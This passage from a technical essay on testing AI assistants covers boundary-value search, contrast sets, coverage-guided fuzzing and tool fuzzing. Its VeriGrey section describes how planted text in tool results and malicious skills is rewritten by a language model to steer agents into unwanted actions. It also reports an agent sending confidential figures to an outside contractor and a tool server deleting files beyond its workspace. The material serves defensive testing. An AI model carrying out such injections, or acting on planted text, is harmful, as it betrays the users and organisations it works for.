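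| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third pairs cross the same boundary, but the third locates it exactly, so it scores higher. To find such pairs, the program samples starting points across the input space and searches around each one. One version tries the neighbouring inputs. Another takes larger and larger steps until the output changes, then narrows the gap between the inputs on either side of the change.

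In the 2020 paper, the researchers tried the idea on the date library of the Julia programming language. The library declares 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149 as its latest possible date. Their program started there, moved forward one day at a time and compared each output with the next, stopping when a difference was more than three standard deviations above the average. The library accepted and correctly printed the first 280 days after its declared maximum. On day 281, it printed a negative year and a 16-digit month number. The researchers found a similar break 162 days before the declared minimum.

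A conventional test one day past the maximum would have shown that the library accepts a date it should presumably reject, but it would have missed the corrupted output, which begins nine months later. The researchers hadn't confirmed with Julia's developers whether this was a bug, and people are unlikely to need dates in that year. Still, the example shows that a system can break far from its declared limit.

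In *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2023) applied the search to 613 functions from Julia's base library and found candidate boundaries in over 70% of them. One candidate involved `max`, which returns the larger of two numbers. Given −1 and a 0 stored as an 8-, 16- or 32-bit unsigned integer, `max` correctly returns 0, but it raises an error if the 0 is stored as a 64-bit unsigned integer. The researchers argue that this is either a bug or something the documentation should mention.

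The method also returns many candidates that testers don't need. For a function that calculates body mass index, the searches produced about 1.28 million distinct candidate pairs, which the researchers grouped into six clusters. For the byte-count function, 34 of the 58 candidates were changes such as −9B to −10B, where the text only gets longer. A high score shows that behaviour changes quickly, so a person still has to decide whether it should change there.

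### Three kinds of boundary in an AI system

AI systems have *declared limits*, such as the ranges in a tool's schema and the context length, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Tool definitions count toward this length, so an assistant with 50 tools has less room for conversation than the same assistant with one. A tester therefore has to count the whole input, including the parts the user never sees.

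Beyond the context limit, an application might return an error or silently drop the oldest messages. Dropped messages are easy to miss because the reply may look the same on both sides of the limit. Hamburg and Roman describe this problem with a bank that charges 1% of each trade but at least €1. For trades of €100.00 and €100.01, the 1% fee rounds to €1.00, the same as the minimum, so these tests can't show which rule the program applied. They recommend testing €99.49 and €100.50, the nearest amounts at which the two rules give different fees. For the calendar assistant, the tester can put the rule against Friday meetings in the first message and ask for a Friday meeting in the last. If the application has dropped the first message, the assistant will probably book the meeting.

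*Learned decision boundaries* are the points where a model's behaviour changes because of its training. The model might choose 30 minutes for "a call with Ana" and 15 for "a quick call with Ana", although nobody has specified what either phrase means. These boundaries are worth testing because an irrelevant change in wording is most likely to change the model's choice near them. The usual explanation for boundary mistakes, that a programmer wrote a condition incorrectly, doesn't apply here because no programmer wrote one. Image classifiers have learned boundaries too. The 2020 paper by Dobslaw and colleagues describes earlier work by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, who compared activity inside neural networks to find images that might lie near a boundary.

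*Boundaries of meaning* are places where a small edit should change the answer. "Move my Thursday call to Friday" and "Move my Friday call to Thursday" contain the same words but require different actions. Sometimes a precise rule defines the boundary, even in text. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) includes an email address that becomes invalid when someone adds a second dot next to the first. For most requests, the tester has to judge whether the edit changes the meaning.

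Comparing the change in meaning with the change in the tool call gives four cases:

| | The tool call stays the same | The tool call changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The meaning stays the same** | correct, if the first call was | the model reacted to an irrelevant difference |
| **The meaning changes** | the model missed the difference | correct, if the new call is the right one |

Boundary value exploration can find only pairs of inputs that produce different outputs, because a pair scores zero when the output doesn't change. If adding "don't" to a request to book a meeting has no effect and the assistant books it anyway, the search will miss the failure. To find it, the tester has to know beforehand that the edit should change the output.

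Researchers in language processing built tests of this kind before chat assistants became common. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test examples that usually changed the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The researchers built these sets for ten datasets, and models performed worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. They also measured how often a model answered every example in a set correctly, so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer.

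The same idea helps to test refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model can't pass both groups by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. The models tested in both projects are now several generations old, so their scores are little guide to current systems, but the test design is still useful.

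Results for conventional programs suggest some caution about using a language model to save the time it takes to write good pairs. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (Guo, Li and Tsuchiya, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o generated inputs for eight C and C++ programs with planted faults. With 50 inputs per program, asking for boundary values made no clear difference to how many faults the inputs detected. GPT-4o hadn't fully analysed the boundaries when asked for boundary values, and it included some boundary values even when not asked for them. A tester who asks a model for boundary tests should therefore check that the tests are at boundaries.

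Models may be more useful for explaining candidates that a search has already found. Akbarova and colleagues asked 27 software professionals to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of 20 boundary pairs. About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% negative. One explanation contained an invented claim, and participants typically rated its usefulness as poor. The explanations could still save time when a search returns thousands of pairs, provided someone checks them before changing the software.

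### What counts as close

Neighbouring inputs are easy to find for durations, since no whole number of minutes lies between 480 and 481. Text has no such natural order, and Feldt and Dobslaw acknowledge that the nearest neighbour of a complex input can be ill-defined. They suggest a general measure based on compression, under which two files are close if they take little more space compressed together than one does alone. But the 2022 paper notes that common compressors may work poorly on short strings, and many requests to an assistant are short.

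Even for the byte-count function, the choice of measure changes the ranking. By difference in output length, the change from 999.9 MB to 1.0 GB scores 2 and the change from 9B to 10B scores 1. The researchers also measured the share of distinct characters that the two outputs don't have in common. This reverses the order, with the change to 1.0 GB scoring 0.63 and the change to 10B scoring 0.75.

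Requests to the assistant have the same problem. In "book Ana on Thursday", changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" takes two single-character edits, while adding "don't" at the front takes six, including the space. Suppose the output distance is 1 whenever the tool calls differ. If input distance is counted in characters, the change of day scores 1/2 and the negation scores 1/6. If it is counted in words, each change is one edit, so both score 1. Neither measure reflects that the negation reverses the whole request.

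Translation is even harder to handle, because a Spanish version of the request shares hardly any words with the English one apart from Ana's name. The two inputs therefore count as far apart, and the pair will score low even if the assistant books the wrong day for one of them. According to the 2023 paper, its string measures are insensitive to meaning, including synonyms and antonyms. A measure of meaning might place translations close together, but the ranking would then depend on how well that measure distinguishes phrases such as "before Thursday" and "by Thursday".

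This objection is serious if testers treat the score as a fact about the system. It matters less if they use the score only to decide which pairs to look at first, and they can compare the rankings from several measures. They can also avoid measuring distance by making only edits they can name, such as changing one number or adding one negation, as someone might when building a contrast set. However, the tests will then cover only the kinds of edit the testers thought of.

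### When the boundary is a curve

Boundary-value analysis also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. A language model may have no exact point at which it starts to fail, because its failure rate can rise gradually. The boundary then depends on the failure rate the team tolerates. Suppose the assistant chooses the wrong tool in 1% of runs when it has 10 tools, 4% when it has 20, 15% when it has 30 and 40% when it has 40. The boundary lies between 20 and 30 tools if the team tolerates a 5% failure rate, and between 30 and 40 if it tolerates 20%.

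One run at each of the four points could easily miss the problem, because the chance that all four pass is 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.60, about 48%. Noise can also create boundaries that don't exist. If two neighbouring requests each fail in 30% of runs, independently of each other, then a single run of each will give one pass and one failure 42% of the time. The pair looks like a boundary even though the system handles both requests equally well. Two runs of the same request can also differ, in which case the input distance is zero and the score is undefined. A mild form of this problem occurred in the 2023 study, where some functions' error messages included memory addresses that changed between runs, which made the results harder to group.

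Testers can adapt the score by replacing the distance between two outputs with the difference between two failure rates. Two requests that both fail 30% of the time then score zero, as they should. But estimating those rates takes repeated runs of each request, so a search with thousands of comparisons needs a very large number of runs. Two direct calls, with 480 and 481 minutes, are normally enough to check the tool's upper limit. Locating the rise in wrong tool choices takes many runs at each number of tools, so the team may be able to measure only a few points along the curve.

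## The case for fuzzing guided by coverage

Covering arrays and boundary tests both start from something a tester has written down, such as a factor, a range or a kind of edit. If nobody thinks to list apostrophes in attendees' names, neither method will target them. The case for coverage-guided fuzzing is that nobody can list every important input in advance, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that trigger new behaviour in the system. The tester still has to decide what to record as new behaviour, which is called the *coverage signal*, and fuzzers for AI systems differ mainly in this choice.

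Coverage-guided fuzzing has a strong record in ordinary software. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues note in *VeriGrey* (2026).

### The fuzzing loop

The basic procedure is the same whatever the signal:

1. Start with a few *seeds*, which are ordinary inputs that the system accepts. Run each one and record what the system does.
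2. Pick an input from the collection.
3. Mutate it by making a change, usually a small one.
4. Run the system on the mutant and record the coverage signal.
5. If the oracle judges the result to be a failure, report the mutant.
6. If the signal contains anything that no earlier run produced, add the mutant to the collection.
7. Go back to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

Coverage determines which inputs to mutate further, and the oracle determines which ones to report. A mutant that adds coverage may not fail, and vice versa. Testers call a fuzzer *black-box* if it uses no information from inside the system, and *grey-box* if it uses a little, as coverage-guided fuzzers do.

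Keeping inputs that haven't failed makes sense because some may be partway to a failure. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails on only one 32-bit value. A random input would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program instead checks the value one byte at a time, with a new branch for each correct byte, a mutant that changes one of the four bytes at random gets the next byte right once in 1,024 tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps each such mutant and always works from the latest needs about 4,100 tries in all. But if the program compares the whole value in one step, no input shows partial progress and coverage doesn't help. A coverage signal is therefore useful only if it detects some of the steps on the way to a failure.

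Fuzzers also need a rule for picking the next input to mutate. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) favour recently added inputs, on the theory that these are more likely to lead to further new behaviour. They found this faster than picking at random, which also worked acceptably.

Mutation is harder when the inputs are text. Random changes to "Book a call with Ana on Thursday" mostly produce gibberish, and a change that leaves it readable may also change the right answer. If "Thursday" becomes "Tuesday", the oracle needs a different date. In *CoCoFuzzing*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem for models that summarise or name pieces of program code. They used ten kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour, and therefore the right answer, unchanged, such as adding an unused variable or a loop that never runs. They also allowed at most three edits per program,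 to keep the added clutter below about 30% of the code. For the calendar assistant, the closest equivalent is rephrasing a request, but a rephrasing, unlike an unused variable, isn't guaranteed to preserve the meaning.

### Why branch coverage doesn't work for a model

Branch coverage records which way a program goes at each decision in its code. This is a reasonable signal in ordinary software, where a new branch usually means the program is doing something different. A neural network makes few such decisions, because it mostly multiplies matrices and applies simple functions to the results. Odena and Goodfellow explain that the underlying code may contain many branches, but these depend mainly on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the input values. A request to book a meeting and a request to cancel one therefore run nearly the same code on different numbers.

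Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. On those networks, a fuzzer guided by code coverage would find no new coverage after its first input.

Coverage of the ordinary code around a model has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a coding agent runs the same code whether the model asks to read a file or to change one. Branch coverage of the agent therefore doesn't show which tool the model chose.

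### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed recording the network's neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that turns its inputs into one number and passes it on, and it counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold *t*. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Here *T* is the set of tests, *N* is the set of neurons, and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. Pei and colleagues printed the formula with "for all" instead of "for at least one", which would count only the neurons that every test activates. Their prose makes clear that they meant "for at least one", and *RobOT* (2021) also defines a covered neuron as one that at least one test activates.

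In their small example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activates four of the same neurons and one new one, coverage rises to 6/8. A higher threshold makes every neuron harder to cover. Wei and colleagues scaled each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and used a threshold of 0.4. At each step they tried all ten kinds of edit and kept the mutant that activated the most new neurons.

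DeepXplore, the system that Pei and colleagues built, isn't a fuzzer in the strict sense, because it calculates which change to make and doesn't rely on random ones. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all put in the same class *c*. It then adjusts the input to increase this quantity:

Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*. The first two terms push one network, *j*, away from the original answer while keeping the others on it. The last term raises the output of a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so the tester doesn't need a label for each input.

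DeepXplore tested 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons and found thousands of such disagreements, taking about a second or less on average to find each one on a laptop. In one case, a self-driving network steered left in a road scene, but steered right and into a guard rail when the picture was slightly darker. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs, although it is disputed whether extra neuron coverage correlates with errors.

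### Distance between activations

Odena and Goodfellow object that neuron coverage is too easy to complete. They cite earlier work in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. After that, hardly any mutant can count as new, however strange. If the fuzzer instead records the exact output of every neuron, almost every input counts as new and the fuzzer keeps nearly everything.

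Their alternative is to keep an input only if its activations lie far from all those already recorded:

min ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′)‖ > *L*, taken over all recorded inputs *x*′

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x*, the bars denote straight-line distance, and *L* is a distance the tester sets. The fuzzer uses a fast approximate method to find the nearest neighbour. It often works well with only the last layer or the one before it, but the tester has to choose the layers by trial and error, and presumably *L* too.

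Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments:

| Goal | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Make a digit classifier produce an invalid number | succeeded in all 10 runs | failed in all 10 runs of 100,000 samples |
| Make 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a classifier disagree | succeeded for 70% of starting images | found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations |
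| Make a small language model produce words from a list of ten | 6 words in 24 hours | 1 word in 24 hours |

The second result is the most impressive because the two versions had agreed on all 10,000 images in the standard test set. The fuzzer could also change each pixel only slightly, so the digit usually remained clear. The first result is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately written the classifier's training code badly to make numerical errors possible. The third comes from a single run of each method on a model trained to imitate Shakespeare one character at a time. Both methods also made that model repeat words, so this easier goal didn't require guidance.

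The experiments show that guidance can help a great deal when failures are rare and the signal is well chosen. They provide little evidence of how well the same rule would work on a large language model, whose activations differ for every rephrasing. A team that uses a model through a commercial API also usually can't record the activations the rule depends on.

### Sequences of tool calls

A tester who can't see inside the model can often still see which tools it calls. VeriGrey, the fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, uses the sequence of calls as its feedback signal. It wraps each tool in a recorder that logs the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs as usual. If a run produces a sequence that isn't already in the database, the fuzzer keeps the input. It also generates more mutants from inputs that produce more new behavior: one for calling a new tool, one for a new step from one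 tool to another, and one for a new sequence as a whole.

The researchers used VeriGrey to look for *indirect prompt injection*, in which text planted in a web page, an email or another tool result makes an agent do something the user didn't ask for. They left the user's request unchanged and mutated only the planted text. Random edits would break the text, so a language model rewrote it, guided by the user's task and the earlier tool calls.

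They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, each with about nine unwanted actions to provoke on average, and a program checks whether each action took place. Each campaign allowed up to 100 runs of the agent. The score is the percentage of unwanted actions that the fuzzer provoked at least once:

| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
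|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 |

These models are no longer current, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the rates. But not all of the difference comes from coverage, because the black-box fuzzer also lacked VeriGrey's method of fitting the planted text to the user's task. The researchers wrote that fuzzer themselves because the code of an existing one wasn't public.

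The ablations, which remove one component at a time, help separate the effects of the coverage signal and the tailored mutation. With GPT-4.1, removing the signal lowered VeriGrey's score by about 11 points, to 59.6, and removing the tailoring lowered it by about 27, to 44.0. Without tailoring, VeriGrey scored only about 6 points higher than the black-box fuzzer. The signal mattered most for the hardest actions, many of which take several steps. VeriGrey provoked 43.3% of these with the signal and 21.6% without it, compared with 88.1% and 79.1% of the easy ones. This fits the argument for guidance, since a longer task leaves more room for partial progress.

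In a case study of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey provoked nine of ten unwanted actions and the black-box fuzzer provoked six. In one case where only VeriGrey succeeded, the agent tried the action twice and failed, each time using a command it hadn't tried before. A later attempt worked. A fuzzer that recorded only success or failure would have treated the first two attempts as worthless.

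The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people extend with downloadable skills. They used ten skills with known malicious content. One made the assistant misbehave in its original form, and eight to ten did after VeriGrey rewrote them, depending on the model. This test had no black-box fuzzer for comparison, so it shows that the assistant was vulnerable but not that coverage helped find the vulnerabilities.

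### Coverage of a list of behaviours

The number of possible tool-call sequences has no natural total, so VeriGrey can detect that a sequence is new but can't measure what share of the possible sequences remains untested. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems in which several agents work together, provides a total by having a language model read the application's source code. The model lists what each agent may do and the orders in which the agents may legitimately act, and coverage is the share of each list that the tests have reached.

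One example application makes short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The script has to come first and the director last, but if the agents can speak freely, the voice and the pictures can come in either order, so there are two legitimate sequences. The application also had a serious defect. Its settings didn't allow an agent to speak twice in a row, so after producing the video the director couldn't take another turn to end the job, and the system went into a loop.

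On 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the legitimate sequences and 91.1% of the individual agents' behaviours. The best of three other fuzzers reached 87.4% and 90.1%. FLARE also found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, whereas the others found only two to six crashes each. This difference in failures found reflects the fuzzers' oracles more than their coverage. FLARE uses language models to compare each run's log with the specification, while two of the other fuzzers look for crashes in ordinary code and the third was designed to provoke harmful text.

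Once its seeds are ready, FLARE leaves the user's request unchanged, because changing it might make the specification wrong. Instead, it changes the temperature, the model behind one of the agents or, where the design allows it, the agents' starting order. FLARE still relies on a list of behaviours, but a model writes it instead of the tester, so the coverage figure depends on what that model included.

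### Code coverage inside the tools

Branch coverage is a poor signal for fuzzing a model, but the tools a model calls are ordinary programs. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) therefore fuzz the tools directly, without the model. They reason that an attacker may be able to influence the arguments a model writes, so a tool should be safe with any arguments its schema allows.

ToFu uses a language model only before the fuzzing starts. The model reads a tool's description, selects suitable checks from a library of 74, and writes about 11 seeds. An ordinary fuzzer then mutates the arguments while keeping them valid under the schema, since the server would otherwise reject most of them before the tool's own code ran. *Edge coverage*, a record of each step from one block of code to another, guides the fuzzer. Many failures don't cause a crash, so the checks use other evidence.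 If a tool's description limits it to one folder, for example, a check can compare that limit with the files the tool opened.

The researchers ran ToFu for 60 seconds per tool on 273 open-source servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They also ran it for 24 hours on each of 34 of these servers. The servers list 3,405 tools, but many wouldn't run without accounts or other services, and ToFu executed about 1,500 in the later ablation runs. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs, and the researchers counted 253 bugs in 118 servers after removing duplicates and false alarms by hand. The most common were returning unsafe text unchanged in the output (115), reaching files outside the permitted folder (64) and letting input forge log entries (58).

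They compared ToFu with five other methods on the same servers:

| Method | How it works | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | a language model reviews each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | searches the code for known weaknesses | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | an agent tries requests written from the tool's documentation | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | traces how input flows through the code, then has an agent try to confirm the result | 48 | 36 |
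| Cisco MCP Scanner | checks descriptions and code without running the tool | 46 | 23 |

These counts can't be used to rank the methods. ToFu's count of 118 servers is what remained of 147 after manual review, while the other methods' figures are mostly unreviewed. The methods also look for different things. Ananto and colleagues acknowledge this and don't give a single ranking. ToFu does add to the other methods, since eight servers had bugs that only ToFu found.

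It is harder to say how much of ToFu's success comes from coverage guidance, because neither the five methods nor the ablations included a version of ToFu without it. Seeds matter a lot. In the ablations, ToFu found 43% fewer candidate bugs when it started without seeds, and 32% fewer when it kept the seeds but both uses of the language model were removed. Choosing the right checks matters too. With all 74 switched on for every tool, over 90% of the reports on tools that ToFu hadn't otherwise flagged were false.

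The timing also suggests that guidance has a limited role. In the 24-hour runs, 73% of tools reached 90% of their final coverage within the first minute. ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within its 60-second budget, and the other 22 took between about two and 70 minutes. Many of these bugs may therefore need only a good seed and a suitable check. Still, 60 seconds allows about 2,600 calls to a tool, far more than would be practical with a language model in the loop.

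### A short run on the calendar assistant

Suppose the calendar assistant also has a `book_room` tool, and a fuzzer starts from a request for a half-hour call with Ana on Thursday at three. The table shows the seed and five mutants. The activation figures are invented, for a tiny network with eight neurons:

| Request | Neurons activated so far | Distance to nearest recorded input | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
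| 1. "Book a half-hour call with Ana on Thursday at three" | 5 of 8 | none yet | `create_event`, 30 minutes |
| 2. The same with "Please" in front | 5 of 8 | 0.2 | `create_event`, 30 minutes |
| 3. The same for 45 minutes | 5 of 8 | 0.4 | `create_event`, 45 minutes |
| 4. The original in Spanish | 6 of 8 | 2.1 | `create_event`, 30 minutes |
| 5. The original plus "and find us a room" | 6 of 8 | 1.3 | `create_event`, 30 minutes, then `book_room` |
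| 6. The original with "Don't" in front | 6 of 8 | 0.6 | `create_event`, 30 minutes |

Neuron coverage treats only request 4 as new, because it activates a sixth neuron. With *L* set to 1, TensorFuzz's rule keeps requests 4 and 5. VeriGrey's signal keeps requests 3 and 5 because it records arguments as well as tool names. It discards the Spanish request because the assistant handled it the same way as the English one, which makes sense if the aim is to find new actions but less sense if Spanish requests are a good starting point for finding failures.

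The tool signal also depends heavily on how much of each call it records. If the assistant responds to the same request by titling the event "Call with Ana" on one run and "Ana call" on the next, the fuzzer counts the second sequence as new. Recording only the tools' names would avoid this, but request 3 would no longer count as new. A tester might reasonably record the names with a few broad classes of argument, such as short, long and out-of-range durations, although this brings back part of the input model.

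Request 6 is the only failure in the table, and it is not new by any of the three signals. As with the search for boundaries, catching it depends on an oracle that accounts for "Don't" reversing the request.

Under ToFu's approach, the fuzzer sends arguments straight to `create_event`. Suppose the code checks the duration, looks up each attendee in turn and saves the event:

| Arguments | Code that runs for the first time | Kept? |
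|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, Ana | duration check, attendee lookup, saving | seed |
| 45 minutes, Ana | none | no |
| 600 minutes, Ana | rejection of a duration that is too long | yes |
| 481 minutes, Ana | none | no |
| 30 minutes, nobody | the step that skips the attendee lookup | yes |

A fuzzer can discover that long meetings are rejected without being given the limit. But once it has tried 600 minutes, code coverage doesn't guide it to try 481. If a programmer had typed 500 where the limit should be 480, a 481-minute meeting would follow the same path as a 30-minute one, and the fuzzer would find the mistake only if it happened to try a value from 481 to 500 and the oracle used the right limit. Two boundary tests, at 480 and 481 minutes, would reveal the mistake.

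### What the agent fuzzers leave out

Ananto and colleagues acknowledge that one of ToFu's main limits is that it tests single calls. Suppose the calendar fails when one call creates an event, another deletes it and a third tries to update it. Each call may work on its own, and ToFu doesn't carry the event's identifier from one to the next. VeriGrey records sequences of calls, but it depends on the agent to produce them and covers only single sessions, so it would miss a failure that depends on something the assistant remembered from last week's conversation.

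Coverage also measures only the tool's own code. Ananto and colleagues give the example of a browser tool that is a thin layer of code over Chromium. Most of the work happens inside Chromium, where ToFu records nothing. Similarly, if a calendar tool passes each event to an online calendar service, a handful of calls could achieve complete edge coverage while leaving the service's behaviour almost untested.

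The fuzzer often doesn't reach a server's main code. Of the servers that other methods flagged and ToFu didn't, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. Running the tools for real is also risky. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started new processes without limit, so a team that fuzzes a calendar tool should give it a copy of the calendar and a disposable machine.

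To reach failures that take several calls to trigger, Ananto and colleagues suggest matching one tool's outputs to another's inputs, such as an identifier that one call returns and the next requires. A fuzzer could then mutate the order of the calls as well as their arguments. They leave this to future work because nobody yet has a good way to find the useful sequences in a large collection of tools.

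## The case that text and tool calls cannot be enumerated

Covering arrays need factors and levels, boundary tests need ranges, and fuzzers need a countable record of what is new. Critics object that an AI system's input interface supplies none of these, so the tester has to make them up and may learn little about the system even by covering the full list. Their argument has four steps, three about text and one about tool calls.

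### Text has no given list of factors

The formal definition of an input model in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) requires a finite set of values for each factor. Ordinary software often supplies both the factors and the values, because a settings file names the options and the documentation lists their permitted values. A text box that accepts any message supplies neither. The calendar assistant's input model lists language, kind of request, conversation length and number of tools, but another tester could just as reasonably list politeness, spelling mistakes, time zones and the number of people who share a name. The interface gives no basis for deciding which list is better or when a list is long enough.

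Lists of the ways text can vary tend to be long. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers for *metamorphic relations*, rules about what should happen to the output when the input changes in a stated way. For example, a paraphrased question should get the same answer. They found 191 relations for 24 language tasks, with input changes ranging from swapping characters to reversing the order of sentences. The catalogue is useful, but its length does not show that it is complete.

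In their taxonomy of tests for language-model software, Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard. All three can generate variations of an input, but none had a clear criterion for when the variations were sufficient.

### One row of the table stands for many prompts

Even with a good list of factors, each row of the table stands for a huge number of prompts, and a pass on one doesn't guarantee a pass on another. Cho and colleagues measured how often such differences between prompts matter. They applied 36 of their relations to four tasks on three models, all now several generations old, changing the input text but not the instructions. In one case, GPT-4 judged that a statement didn't follow from a description, but reversed its judgment after the researchers paraphrased the input. Over about 560,000 tests, the models broke the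 expected relation 18% of the time. Randomness explains only part of this. The researchers reran 99,099 of the failing tests nine more times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs.

The result supports the critics, though perhaps only in part. The relation held in the other 82% of tests, so the result on one prompt is some evidence about similar prompts. The failure rate also ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the kind of edit, and a systematic tester could reply that the kind of edit belongs in the list of factors.

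### Whether a combination makes sense depends on its meaning

A generator can leave out forbidden combinations once someone has listed them. But when the test is a piece of text, someone often has to read the finished test to know whether it is a valid example of the combination it was written to cover.

A test might combine a request that is missing a detail with a conversation of 50 turns. The last message asks for a call with Ana on Thursday and gives no time. But in turn 12, whoever wrote the conversation had the user mention that calls with Ana are always at three. The request is now complete, so an assistant that books the call for three has behaved correctly, but the oracle reports a failure. No constraint on the factors would have prevented this, because "missing a detail" and "50 turns" are compatible, and the mistake is in the text of one concrete test.

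Cho and colleagues checked 967 apparent failures by hand and found many mistakes of this type. Only 62% of the failures were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. One edit, meant to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?", turned "capital" into "apitpul". Even a sensible edit may suit one task and not another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" leaves the answer to a question about buildings unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may legitimately raise its sentiment score.

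Earlier methods of generating text tests had similar problems. *AEON* (2022) reports that human annotators judged 71% of the generated cases to differ in meaning from the originals and 57% to be unnatural. In 44% of cases the edit had changed the right answer, so any failure on those cases was a false alarm. A team that generates thousands of prompts from a covering array should expect to check the prompts as well as the replies.

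### Tool calls are typed, but their histories are not

Tool calls look like the place where this argument should break down, since a schema lists every tool and the type of every argument. The number of possible orders is already a problem. If an assistant has ten tools and can make up to five calls, repeats included, there are

10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110

possible sequences before the model has chosen a single argument. With 50 tools there are 318,877,550. Arguments multiply these numbers. Duration and attendee count allow 9,786 valid pairs for one call to `create_event`, so two such calls in a row allow about 96 million. Many sequences are pointless, such as five weather lookups, but only someone who understands the tools can say which.

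Earlier state makes the space larger still. A call to `create_event` for Thursday at three may have one effect on an empty calendar and another if that hour is taken. *AgentAssay* (2026), which sets out a framework for testing agents, defines an agent's state as its position in the workflow, its stored values and a fingerprint of the recent conversation. Since conversations are in natural language, the number of states is infinite. The framework therefore groups states into a finite number of classes and scores coverage as

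1 − *e*^(−*n*/λ)

where *n* is the number of classes the tests have reached. Here λ isn't the index of a covering array. It is the number of classes the tester expects for that type of agent. If the tests reach 50 classes, coverage is 63% when the tester expects 50 and 39% when the tester expects 100. This is a clear instance of the critics' complaint, because the same tests on the same agent get a different score when the tester's expectation changes.

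The text that tools return is also open-ended. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to forward the quarterly financials to the billing head. The agent searches the contacts and finds an internal billing head and an external contractor with billing authority. It takes the first result, the contractor, and sends confidential figures outside the company. Every call in the chain had valid arguments, and the failure came from a search result that no schema describes.

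Even the ordinary code around a model depends on these histories. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines a random sample of 700 branch conditions that depend on model output. About 22% test the context the agent has built up, and another 25% test the results of its actions. Tests drawn from a table of opening messages may never reach those branches.

### Sampling with a language model

A tester who accepts these four steps can still sample the input interface, and a language model can write the samples. Chen and colleagues built SafeAudit, which does this for unsafe tool use, such as sending a document to the wrong person.

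A model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and writes 25 abstract patterns. Each pattern has a user's goal, a chain of three to five tool calls, and a point where one call returns something ambiguous, outdated or deceptive and a later call relies on it. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases with different users and situations, such as a start-up's finance chief running payroll or a charity treasurer paying out grants. Some users are in a hurry, and some tell the agent not to check with them. This makes 500 cases for each *environment*, a simulated setting with its own tools, such as email or travel booking.

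The researchers also wanted to know how much of this an existing benchmark already covers. They didn't want to compare the wording of cases, because similar cases may expose different weaknesses. They count a new case as covered if a rule drawn from the benchmark would have prevented the unsafe action:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that should prevent the failure.
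2. An algorithm repeatedly picks the rule that makes the most remaining benchmark cases safe, until none remain. People then remove duplicates, which leaves between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
3. The agent runs every new case with a rule added to its system prompt. If a judge model calls the result safe, the researchers drop the case. They try the next rule on the cases that are left.
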